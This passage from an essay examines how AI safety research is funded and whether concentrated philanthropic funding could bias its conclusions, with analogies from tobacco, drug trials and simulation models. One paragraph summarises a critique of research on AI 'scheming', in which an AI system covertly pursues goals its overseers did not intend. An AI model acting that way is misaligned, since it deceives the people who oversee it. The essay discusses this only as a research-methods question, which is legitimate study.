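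A private foundation has to disclose more: its Form 990-PF names its large contributors and lists every grant and investment, so a reader can use it to confirm a payment that the recipient never mentioned. But it is hard to know which organization's return to check. InfluenceWatch, a directory run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists several organizations connected to Moskovitz and Tuna: Good Ventures, the Open Philanthropy Project Fund, a political arm called the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and Open Philanthropy Advisors, which Tuna formed at the end of 2024. Someone who searches only for "Coefficient Giving" will miss most of the older payments.

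Recipients also change names and move between organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* page records a $999,000 Coefficient grant to the nonprofit Training for Good that supported the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists that now belongs to a different nonprofit, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A project that operates inside a larger charity doesn't file its own return, and the charity's return may not list the project's money separately.

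Returns also arrive late. A charity has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file, and can extend that by six. If its financial year is the calendar year, it could receive a grant in January 2025 and not report it until November 2026, 22 months later. The tax agency then needs time to post the return. AI safety funding has grown so quickly that an organisation may now be much larger than it was in its latest return. Coefficient committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

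The rules differ outside the United States. British charities, for example, must file accounts within ten months of their year-end but generally do not have to name their donors.

### Databases that combine the sources

Trace is the broadest compilation. Manifund, which runs it, is also a platform where people fund charitable projects, many of them in AI safety, so it takes part in the field it tracks. At launch, Trace covered $2.8 billion in funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. It draws on funders' databases, Form 990s and recipients' own disclosures.

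Trace is very good for finding leads but less reliable for calculating totals. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong. Where a funder does not report its donations, Trace uses a guess, marked as an estimate. Trace lists a general grant from Tallinn to the Tarbell Center, a journalism charity, under "Training pipelines" and small gifts to the center under "Advocacy", so anyone using Trace to total advocacy spending would include some journalism.

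Missing funders are harder to notice than wrong labels. Trace lists eleven funders for Tarbell, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page lists seven others that Trace doesn't. They include ACX Grants, a small grant programme that is one of Trace's stated data sources. It is worth following the source link beside each Trace entry to check the label, and searching elsewhere for funders that Trace doesn't list.

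### Where the trail breaks

A donor-advised fund can hide a donor completely, because the charity that runs the account reports the grant under its own name and doesn't have to name the person who recommended it. Epoch labels gifts from Tallinn, Carl Shulman and Likith Govindaiah as coming from such funds, but a recipient can also list such a gift as anonymous. A private foundation can also pay into a donor-advised fund, and its Form 990-PF then shows that payment but not where the money went next.

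About 40% of the 2022 money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which regrants donations in small amounts to individuals and new projects, came from Open Philanthropy, according to the forum post *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. A researcher who thanks the fund in a footnote has probably received some of that money, though Open Philanthropy's staff did not choose the researcher. Some recipients are also missing from the fund's public reports. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants in one reporting period and wrote that 52 recipients, about one in six, had asked to stay out of the public report. Those recipients' grants came to $1.41 million, or 11% of the money recommended.

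Advisers can also influence grants they don't fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff write that they expect to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026, plus additional money from dozens of other funders they advise. A grant from one of those funders may reflect the judgment of Coefficient's staff even if it doesn't name Coefficient.

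Companies that are not charities do not file Form 990, so outsiders can see little of their finances. These include AI companies that pay for evaluations, for-profit evaluators that accept the payments, and the limited liability companies through which some billionaires give. The forum post estimated that four AI companies spent $32 million a year on their own safety teams, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. It reached that figure by guessing the size of each team and multiplying by typical pay and overheads.

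Political nonprofits, which US tax law calls 501(c)(4) organisations, do not have to name their donors publicly either. One of these, Public First, set out to raise at least $50 million to back candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First is publicly known because Anthropic announced it. Public First planned to work through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. A super PAC must name its donors, but when a donor is a political nonprofit, the filing only has to show the nonprofit's name.

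Groups on the other side benefit from the same lack of transparency. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the New York Post quoted the director of Build American AI criticizing "doomers" without saying who funded the group. Build American AI belongs to a political operation whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

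### Why the totals disagree

People who argue about this money quote totals that differ more than a hundredfold. Most of these totals can be traced to a real record, but they measure different things, and people leave out what each one measures when they repeat it.

| Total | Who calculated it | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| $336 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | One funder's past grants for reducing extreme risks from AI |
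| $2.879 billion | Nirit Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past grants, transfers between affiliates and projections |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project, April 2026 | Past giving by a network of donors, to all causes |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project, April 2026 | Shares that Anthropic's founders say they will give away |

The smallest figure, $336 million, comes from the forum post, which drew on Open Philanthropy's grant database. That was 12% of the $2.8 billion in total giving. The post counted only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and left out fairness, privacy and the effects on jobs. It is marked as updated in January 2025, but the text still treats 2023 as the latest full year. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone is half of $336 million, so the post's total almost certainly excludes most of that year.

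Adding Coefficient's later figures brings the total to about $855 million by the end of 2025. If Coefficient meets its target of more than $1 billion for 2026, the total will reach roughly $1.9 billion. These totals are approximate because Coefficient's figures cover technical safety, security and the training of new people, which may not match the post's definition. Still, $336 million is out of date as a current total, and is less than a fifth of the $1.9 billion.

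Estimates for the same year can differ depending on what counts as AI safety funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, while Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. The bulletin added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which, the GCR Opportunities Fund, covers global catastrophic risks in general. The bulletin also states that it has no figure for Coefficient's unpublished grants.

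Multi-year grants create another discrepancy. The Redwood Research grant was listed earlier as $36 million, but Coefficient says its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years. If the smaller figure is one year's payment, both are correct, and adding them would count that payment twice, for a total of about $106 million.

#### Weiss-Blatt's total

Weiss-Blatt's figures have risen quickly. One of her posts, saved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, discusses two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million. She pointed out that neither included Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, worth $665 million on paper, and that adding it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion.

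The October total combines past grants, transfers between affiliated organisations and projections. The past grants are the most reliable part, since a reader can check each one against the funders' databases. Trace's $2.8 billion is very close to Weiss-Blatt's total but does not confirm it, because Trace includes its own estimates for funders who do not report, and the two totals could be counting different things.

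Transfers inflate a total because the same dollars appear more than once. Counting both Buterin's whole gift and the Future of Life Institute's grants to the Center for Humane Technology and Tarbell may count $650,000 twice, which hardly matters. Payments between affiliates can matter far more. Suppose a foundation receives $600 million from a donor and moves $300 million of it to a sister organisation, which pays $20 million to researchers. Adding every transaction gives $920 million, although the donor gave $600 million and the researchers have received $20 million.

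Projections count money that nobody has handed over yet, and a small assumption can produce a large number. The bulletin projects that Longview will move $350 million in 2026, a figure reached by doubling the $177 million rise in the total on Longview's website during the first half of the year. That is a reasonable forecast, but it could easily be wrong by $100 million, and readers can't distinguish it from recorded grants once it is added to a grand total. A better count of what AI safety groups have actually received would keep Weiss-Blatt's past grants, remove the transfers and list the projections separately.

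#### Bull Moose's total

In late April 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report about effective altruist donors and the people around Anthropic (Bull Moose Project, *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, 2026). The report says that these donors had already deployed $5.9 billion and had publicly committed another $37.8 billion. The figure in the title is the sum of these two amounts, rounded down.

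Most of the first sum is not AI money, because it includes the $3.9 billion that Coefficient gave across all its causes. InfluenceWatch counted $128 million in criminal justice grants by 2020. On the calculation above, Coefficient's AI safety grants came to about $855 million by the end of 2025, so more than three quarters of the $3.9 billion probably went elsewhere. AI's share has been rising, but in 2025 it was still only about a third of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the report were updated on the same basis, it would also count the health programme money described in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

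The other $2 billion appears to come from people Bull Moose places in the same network, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The report puts the network's political donations at more than $611 million, almost all of it to Democrats. That is a large sum and fair to criticize, but it is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Buzzetti nevertheless told the press in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* that the groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", even though the total includes money for bednets. The New York Post then presented the $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune.

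The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's March estimate of the Anthropic founders' revocable pledges. Since the company went public, that figure has greatly understated the wealth they have promised. None of it should be counted as money spent on AI safety until the founders give some.

Reported totals conflict even when they cover all of one funder's giving. InfluenceWatch reports that in February 2026 Coefficient and Good Ventures put their combined giving at over $4 billion. Adding the $2 billion Berger expected for 2026 would bring that to about $6 billion, but by November Pollard was reporting more than $8 billion. Multi-year commitments may explain the gap, or the later figure may include other donors' money. A reader would want to know whether "directed" means paid, promised or recommended before using either figure.

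### Measuring how much a recipient depends on a funder

These totals don't show whether a particular organisation could risk displeasing its donors. Judging that requires knowing each funder's share of its money. The Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI, is a good example because Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page breaks down its receipts by funder.

Economists measure concentration in a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and the same sum works for donors. Write each funder's share as a fraction of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

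H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for a single funder and 1/n for n equal funders, so eleven equal funders would give about 0.09. Squaring the shares gives large funders disproportionate weight. This is appropriate because an organisation could close if it lost a donor who gives 89% of its funding, whereas losing one who gives 2% would be an inconvenience.

| Funder of the Tarbell Center, 2022–26 | Amount | Share | Share squared |
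|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 0.889 | 0.7898 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 0.081 | 0.0066 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.006 | 0.0000 |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.002 | 0.0000 |
| Total | $25,993,457 | 1 | 0.797 |

The index is about 0.80. Trace lists eleven funders, but Tarbell's receipts are as concentrated as if they came from 1.25 funders of equal size (1 ÷ 0.80).

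Only large errors in the data would change this. If the seven funders missing from Trace had given $2 million between them, Coefficient's share would still be 83%, down from 89%. The error could also be in the other direction. The EA Infrastructure Fund is a regranting fund, like the Long-Term Future Fund, and if all the money it gave Tarbell had come from Coefficient, the index would rise to 0.84.

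The index's more serious limitation is that it measures past funding, while a funder's leverage comes from its power to refuse the next grant. The better measure is the share of next year's budget that depends on a decision the funder has not yet made.

Two organisations can get the same share of their past income from one funder but differ in how much they would suffer if it stopped funding them. Suppose that share is 75% for both, and each plans to spend $10 million next year. The first already has two years of the funder's money in the bank, so if it publishes something the funder dislikes, it can keep all its staff and spend two years looking for other support. The second needs the funder to renew a $7 million grant in March, and a refusal would remove 70% of its budget within weeks.

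The historical index can also make a group look much more independent than it is. For example, a donor who has supplied 5% of the group's income since it began may have just offered 60% of next year's.

A reader making this calculation for Tarbell would need its planned budget, its cash in hand and the date when Coefficient's current support runs out. Form 990 gives past spending and assets, and the funder's database or the recipient may give the length of a grant. If the budget is not public, last year's spending is a usable substitute, provided the organisation has not grown much. It also helps to know whether a grant is for general support or for one project, since losing a project grant may end only that project.

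The timing of a grant's renewal can matter more than the funder's share of donations. Coefficient supplies nearly all the donations that Epoch lists, but its renewal runs for three years. Unless the agreement lets Coefficient stop payments early, a finding that annoyed it in 2027 would cost Epoch little at first. The same finding in 2029, with the next renewal undecided, could cost Epoch most of its donated income.

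## How funding could change conclusions, and how each route would show

### The capture argument

Critics of AI safety funding seldom set out their argument in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The field depends on a few funders.
2. Those funders hold a definite view, which is that advanced AI could be catastrophic.
3. Depending on them changes what people publish.
4. The field's agreement that AI is dangerous is therefore weak evidence that it is.

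Researchers who fall out with Coefficient Giving can take AI safety jobs at AI companies, governments or universities, which is the best objection to the claim that they depend on it. A nonprofit has fewer options. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's contributions fell to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. It kept paying its researchers from savings, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The tax return doesn't show whether a funder had lost interest or a grant had run out. At the 2024 rate of spending, the remaining assets would have lasted a little over two years, so Redwood could have risked upsetting a donor, but not indefinitely.

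The premise that the funders share one view holds only in a narrow form, since they agree that the risk from AI is serious but disagree about much else. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre AI policy groups, and that the shortage was of promising applicants. The money was for groups that aim to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, so it was open to people with a range of politics but not to those who think the risk is negligible. The capture argument is therefore a reasonable challenge to the field's view of how serious the risk is, but a poor one to its views on, for example, export controls.

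Defenders can answer the claim that dependence changes what people publish by comparing donors with cigarette makers. A cigarette maker profits when the public believes something false, but a donor who is wrong about AI has wasted a fortune, and so has every reason to want accurate research. I see no flaw in this as a point about motive, but a donor can sincerely want the truth and still find sceptical proposals unconvincing.

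 Some of these donors also own shares in AI companies, so their interests are more mixed than the objection allows.

Funding could change conclusions without anyone intending it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* is a critique from inside effective altruism, where "Moloch" means a bad outcome that emerges without anyone choosing it. It describes how the movement ranked AI safety as a top cause, which then drew its members into AI companies such as Anthropic.

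Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to agreement within the field. Experiments that outsiders can repeat are separate evidence, as are the opinions of academics who take no money from these donors.

### Is it a genetic fallacy?

Defenders can also reply that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that this charge is right when someone concludes that a belief is false merely because it was formed unreliably. Whether a belief is true depends on its content, and even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. To infer that a belief is false from its origin, a critic would have to show that the process usually produces false beliefs, which critics of AI safety funding have not shown about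 grants.

But people also use the origin of a belief to support it. Someone might argue that the best explanation for hundreds of experts fearing AI is that they studied the evidence and it pointed that way. This is a claim about why the experts believe something, so it is fair to offer a rival explanation, such as that experts who disagreed didn't get grants. Klement thinks such a reply can defeat the argument while leaving open whether the belief is true. He compares it to seeing a man in a business suit enter a convenience store and inferring that he will buy something. The inference fails if the man is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Who paid the experts is the same kind of extra fact, though usually much less decisive.

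The capture argument is a legitimate reply to a count of how many experts hold a view, but using it to dismiss an experiment is a fallacy. If a group publishes its code and data and outsiders get the same result, the group's funding doesn't affect whether the result is correct, though it may help explain why the group chose that experiment.

### Instruction and self-censorship

The crudest way to influence a conclusion is to tell the recipient what to write. This would leave documents, such as a grant agreement that gives the funder approval over the text, or two drafts showing that the conclusion changed after the funder read the first. Anyone involved could leak them, so a sensible funder would avoid this approach.

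Researchers can censor themselves without any message from a funder, by guessing what would be unwelcome and leaving it out. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers became reluctant to start projects that they didn't expect to be approved. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. The pressure at OpenAI favoured reassuring claims, so self-censorship doesn't always make AI look more dangerous.

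Self-censorship is unlikely to leave incriminating emails, so finding none is almost no evidence against it. More likely signs are a difference between what people publish and what they say anonymously or after leaving their jobs, a series of abandoned projects, or conclusions that become more cautious shortly before a grant comes up for renewal.

### Choice of questions

Funders can also mislead people with good research. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share work that is accurate, and often high-quality, but misleading on something important. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos. Hueper showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers found this useful because it drew attention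 to another cause of the same disease.

A reader would have had to compare the questions the industry paid for with those other scientists were asking, because checking Hueper's results would not have revealed the problem. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that past grants went mainly to technical AI safety, with little for research on how people interact with AI. Its examples are grant programmes run by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a company and a government appear to share a preference that critics attribute to philanthropists. Cost may explain part of this preference, since a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

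Funders' influence would show more clearly if a topic stayed popular after the case for it weakened. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in this field try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. The publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind, which pays for its own research, was pulling back from some of this work. If groups that depended on grants kept expanding theirs after seeing the same results as DeepMind, that would suggest the grants were sustaining interest in the topic.

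### Choice of people

A selection effect can build up quickly. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 50 of whom are worried about AI. In each of three rounds, the funder renews the grants of 80% of the worried researchers and 40% of the others, and those who lose their grants leave the field. The fractions in the table are averages.

| | Worried | Others | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
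| After round 1 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| After round 2 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| After round 3 | 25.6 | 3.2 | 89% |

The ratio of worried researchers to others doubles each round, because the worried are renewed at 80%, twice the 40% rate for the others. A milder preference would change the ratio more slowly. If the funder renewed 80% of the worried and 70% of the others, the worried share would reach 60% after three rounds and 79% after ten.

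Interviews with the 29 or so researchers who remain would not uncover this, since each could truthfully say that the money had never changed their mind. The evidence would come from the 71 who left, of whom only about a third were worried, so an investigator should find the rejected applicants and compare what they wrote before applying with what the successful ones wrote. A large gap would still be ambiguous, because the worried researchers might have sent better proposals. Reviewers who scored the proposals without knowing the applicants' views could help settle that.

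The example also assumes a single funder. If another one hired the people who lost their grants, the field would change much less.

### Careers, institutions and friendships

Researchers who keep their grants also train students and decide whom to hire, so a funder's early choices can have effects long after the funding ends. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* illustrates this with an imaginary student who joins a campus reading group, finds the community's web forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and goes to work for an AI company while still following safety research on the same forums. The study identifies four practices that sustain the community: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of a monoculture that relies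 heavily on trust and reputation.

Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds MATS and similar programmes. If this funding influenced researchers' conclusions, the signs would be shared reading lists, recruitment from the same few programmes, and footnotes that lead back to the same people, like those that troubled Josh Marshall in the RAND report. An organisation may keep these habits after changing funders. However, every discipline trains its own successors, so these signs would show that the field is narrow, but not whether its funders made it so.

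Friendship can have a similar effect. Many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, former colleagues or partners at other safety groups and AI companies, and some have them at funders. A researcher who publishes a doubt could lose friends as well as a grant. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding networks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of friendship. One test is to compare grant recipients with members of the same circle who fund their own work. If both groups make the same mistakes, money is probably not the main cause.

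Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe how research on ape language went wrong, largely through enthusiasm. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child, and she learned 132 signs in the first few years. Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he recorded and counted Nim's signs systematically. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published.

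Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, saw similar dangers in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. They wrote that a small, overlapping set of authors had produced most of the papers, that many of these authors already expected very powerful AI soon, and that the work relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. They were criticising the methods of experiments published by mid-2025, and they say they want more rigour because they take the risks seriously. Whoever funds the research, the sign of this problem would be weak controls that nobody in the group objects to.

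### When the belief comes first

Sometimes funders support researchers who already hold the view they favor. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* recounts a dispute over Harvard doctors who took sugar industry money and blamed fat for heart disease. Their defenders replied that the doctors had published influential work blaming fat before they took the money. John Yudkin, the main scientist who blamed sugar, had funding from the dairy and egg industries.

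In AI safety, too, some opinions came before the money. Nick Bostrom published his best-known illustration of the danger, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, in 2003, thirteen years before Open Philanthropy began its AI programme. A reader can check for this by looking for statements that predate a person's first grant, and for opinions that people kept after losing one. Such a record is good evidence that a person did not adopt an opinion for money, but it does not rule out a selection effect across the field.

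### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how much damage this can do even when every researcher is honest. Its example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed the theory but warned that the drugs could endanger patients' lives. His group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks.

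Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change, but the money helped him publish prolifically and become influential, and counting heartbeats gradually became the standard method. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs killed patients. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Many of the researchers industry had funded helped lead that trial, which is further evidence of their honesty.

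To check that selection alone could produce this result, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers who choose between a drug that works 45% of the time and no treatment, which works 50% of the time. In each round the researchers test whichever option they think is better, share their data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Their methods differ, so some of them see the drug succeed more often than it really does. In one set of runs, a company funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%, and the money pays for up to 100 extra trials per round. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field:

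chance of copying researcher k = k's trials per round ÷ everyone's trials per round

A funded researcher who runs 175 trials is therefore 2.3 times as likely to train the newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs 75. Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the right answer, although the money never changed any researcher's beliefs or choice of experiment. Funding had no such effect when everyone's methods were equally good, because there were then no researchers with worse methods for the company to select.

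A public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because the company had already made the researchers it favoured more productive by funding them. The community did better when the public funder ignored trials the company had paid for.

One weakness of the model is its assumption that the company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes that assumption. In its simulation, the funder learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce welcome results. The funder can still disrupt the consensus, and does so more easily when the scientists' methods vary more. Adding a second funder who chooses scientists at random weakens the effect, so the paper suggests exploring lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check. It also cautions that the simulation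 is much simpler than real science.

In both models, the funder prefers the wrong answer. A donor who favours worried researchers would move the field towards the truth by the same process if the worry were justified. The simulations therefore show that honest researchers can form a misleading consensus, but whether AI safety has one depends on how good its funders' judgment was. The most useful check is to look for an AI safety equivalent of counting heartbeats, a quick test that tends to give the answer the funder expects. If slower, more direct tests disagree with it, the funder's favourite method is probably skewing the field's conclusions.

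### Misleading people with true results

A funder can also influence which results people hear about without changing the research. In the model built by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists test a new option that is slightly better than an old one. Policy makers, who do no research, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on genuine results, but only those that favour the old option. In many runs, the scientists correctly concluded that the new option was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that the old one was.

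This works because small studies often give misleading results by chance. If the new option succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten trials will record fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists each running one such study would give the propagandist about five misleading results per round. If each study had 1,000 trials, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading.

A propagandist who pays for new studies and hides the unwelcome ones does best by keeping each study very small. With enough money for 1,000 trials, they could run each trial as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so in which the new option failed. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour the new option, leaving them nothing to publish. But sharing other people's results is cheaper, and often more effective when many scientists are working on a hard problem. *Industry influencing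 collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) used a less simplified model and also found that filtering results, or steering research towards uninformative experiments, was a plausible threat.

Well-meaning people can have a similar effect. Weatherall and his co-authors simulated a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round. This balance slowed the policy makers' progress towards the truth, and never improved it, compared with reporting all the results or two chosen at random.

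The same could happen with AI if a newsletter shared only alarming experiments, or a company only reassuring ones. A reader would need to compare what the newsletter or company shared with everything researchers had found, including the tests in which nothing happened, because checking each shared experiment would not expose the problem.

### How far to discount a funded finding

The policy makers in that model go wrong because they treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's. A reader who knows about the funding can adjust for it with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

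odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the risk is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

In this example, which uses invented figures, a reader starts with even odds that an AI system poses a high risk. An independent group would report high risk with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not. A group whose funder expects high risk would report it with probability 0.95 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not. The table shows what the reader should believe after each report.

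| | Independent group | Funded group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high risk after a report of high risk | 80% | 61% |
| Probability of high risk after a report of low risk | 20% | 11% |

A warning from the independent group multiplies the odds that a danger is real by 4, while one from the funded group multiplies them by only about 1.6. The funded group is better at catching real dangers, but it raises so many false alarms that its warnings are weaker evidence.

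A report of low risk from the funded group should make the reader more confident than the same report from the independent group, because the funded group would report low risk only 5% of the time if the danger were real. Myers (1998) makes this argument about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, following an earlier model by Calvert. A leader learns a great deal when an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it.

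By the same calculation, three warnings from funded groups would raise the probability to about 80%, the same as one warning from an independent group, provided that the three groups make their mistakes independently. If they share a funder, a training programme and a method, the second and third warnings may add very little.

The hardest number to estimate is how often a group would report high risk if there were none. The group's past reports help, particularly if it said beforehand what result would count as safe. Researchers can measure the effect of funding more directly in drug trials. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same drugs with and without the maker's sponsorship, and found that the drugs looked substantially more effective when the maker sponsored the trial.

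A reader also has to know which conclusion the funder would prefer, which is not always obvious. A report that Anthropic's model is dangerous would fit Moskovitz and Tuna's concerns about AI, but it could reduce the value of the Anthropic shares they set aside for charity. The two pressures may partly cancel, and a reader who considers only one will overestimate the bias or mistake its direction.

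People may be inclined to discount funded claims too much. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which an alleged conflict of interest strongly reduced people's belief in a scientist's claim, and notes that such allegations are fairly easy to make. In the invented example, someone who dismissed the funded group's warning entirely would stay at 50% instead of moving to the correct 61%.

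## What studies of sponsors have found in other fields

### Drugs, devices and food

In medicine, most reports of clinical trials name their funders, so researchers can sort trials by who paid and count how often each group favours the product. They have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

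The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017 for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by drug or device companies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. So if 50 in every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane grades the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

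Lundh's team found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or handled dropouts, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader using a standard checklist of methods would therefore have missed the bias. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, which a reader can check by comparing a report's summary with its tables.

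Oostrom found that drug companies sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, and that they pick weaker drugs to compare them with. But even when she compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals, which removes both effects, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was the sponsor. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials paid for by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Most of the gap came from unfavorable trials going unpublished, and it shrank after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

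Some researchers reject the idea of funding bias. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that people should stop treating industry money as inherently corrupting, because company studies do not always differ from others. One exception to the usual pattern is *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which pools 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that protect the arteries, and reports larger benefits in those without company money. A possible reason is that a company loses money if flattering animal studies lead it into expensive human trials that fail. The company-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, though the difference could be chance.

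The table puts the statin conclusions beside three other comparisons. The first row comes from Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*, the second from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, and the last from *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*.

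| Studies | Favourable with company involvement | Favourable in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 85% | 50% (government funding) |
| Most-cited clinical trials, 2019–22 | 92% (company funding only) | 80% (company and other funding) |
| Animal studies of statins, conclusions | 95% | 75% (no company funding) |
| Articles in ten nutrition journals, 2018 | 56% | 10% (no company involvement) |

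The nutrition gap is the widest and the hardest to interpret. Articles unfavorable to the food industry were about equally common in both groups, so the difference lies in how many articles were neutral. Many of the independent articles may have had no bearing on any company's products.

### Tobacco and the choice of question

Sponsorship made a far bigger difference in reviews of other people's research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 39 that found passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Two assessors graded each review's quality without knowing who had written it. After adjusting for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times higher when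 authors had tobacco ties.

An odds ratio of 88 means that if an author without industry ties had a 10% chance of finding passive smoking harmless, an author with ties would have had about a 91% chance, which is roughly nine times as high, not 88 times. The sample was small and the margin of error wide, but even at the low end of that margin, the author with ties would have had a 65% chance. The study cannot show whether the industry changed these authors' minds or chose people who already doubted the harm, but someone reading a single review has the same reason to be cautious in either case.

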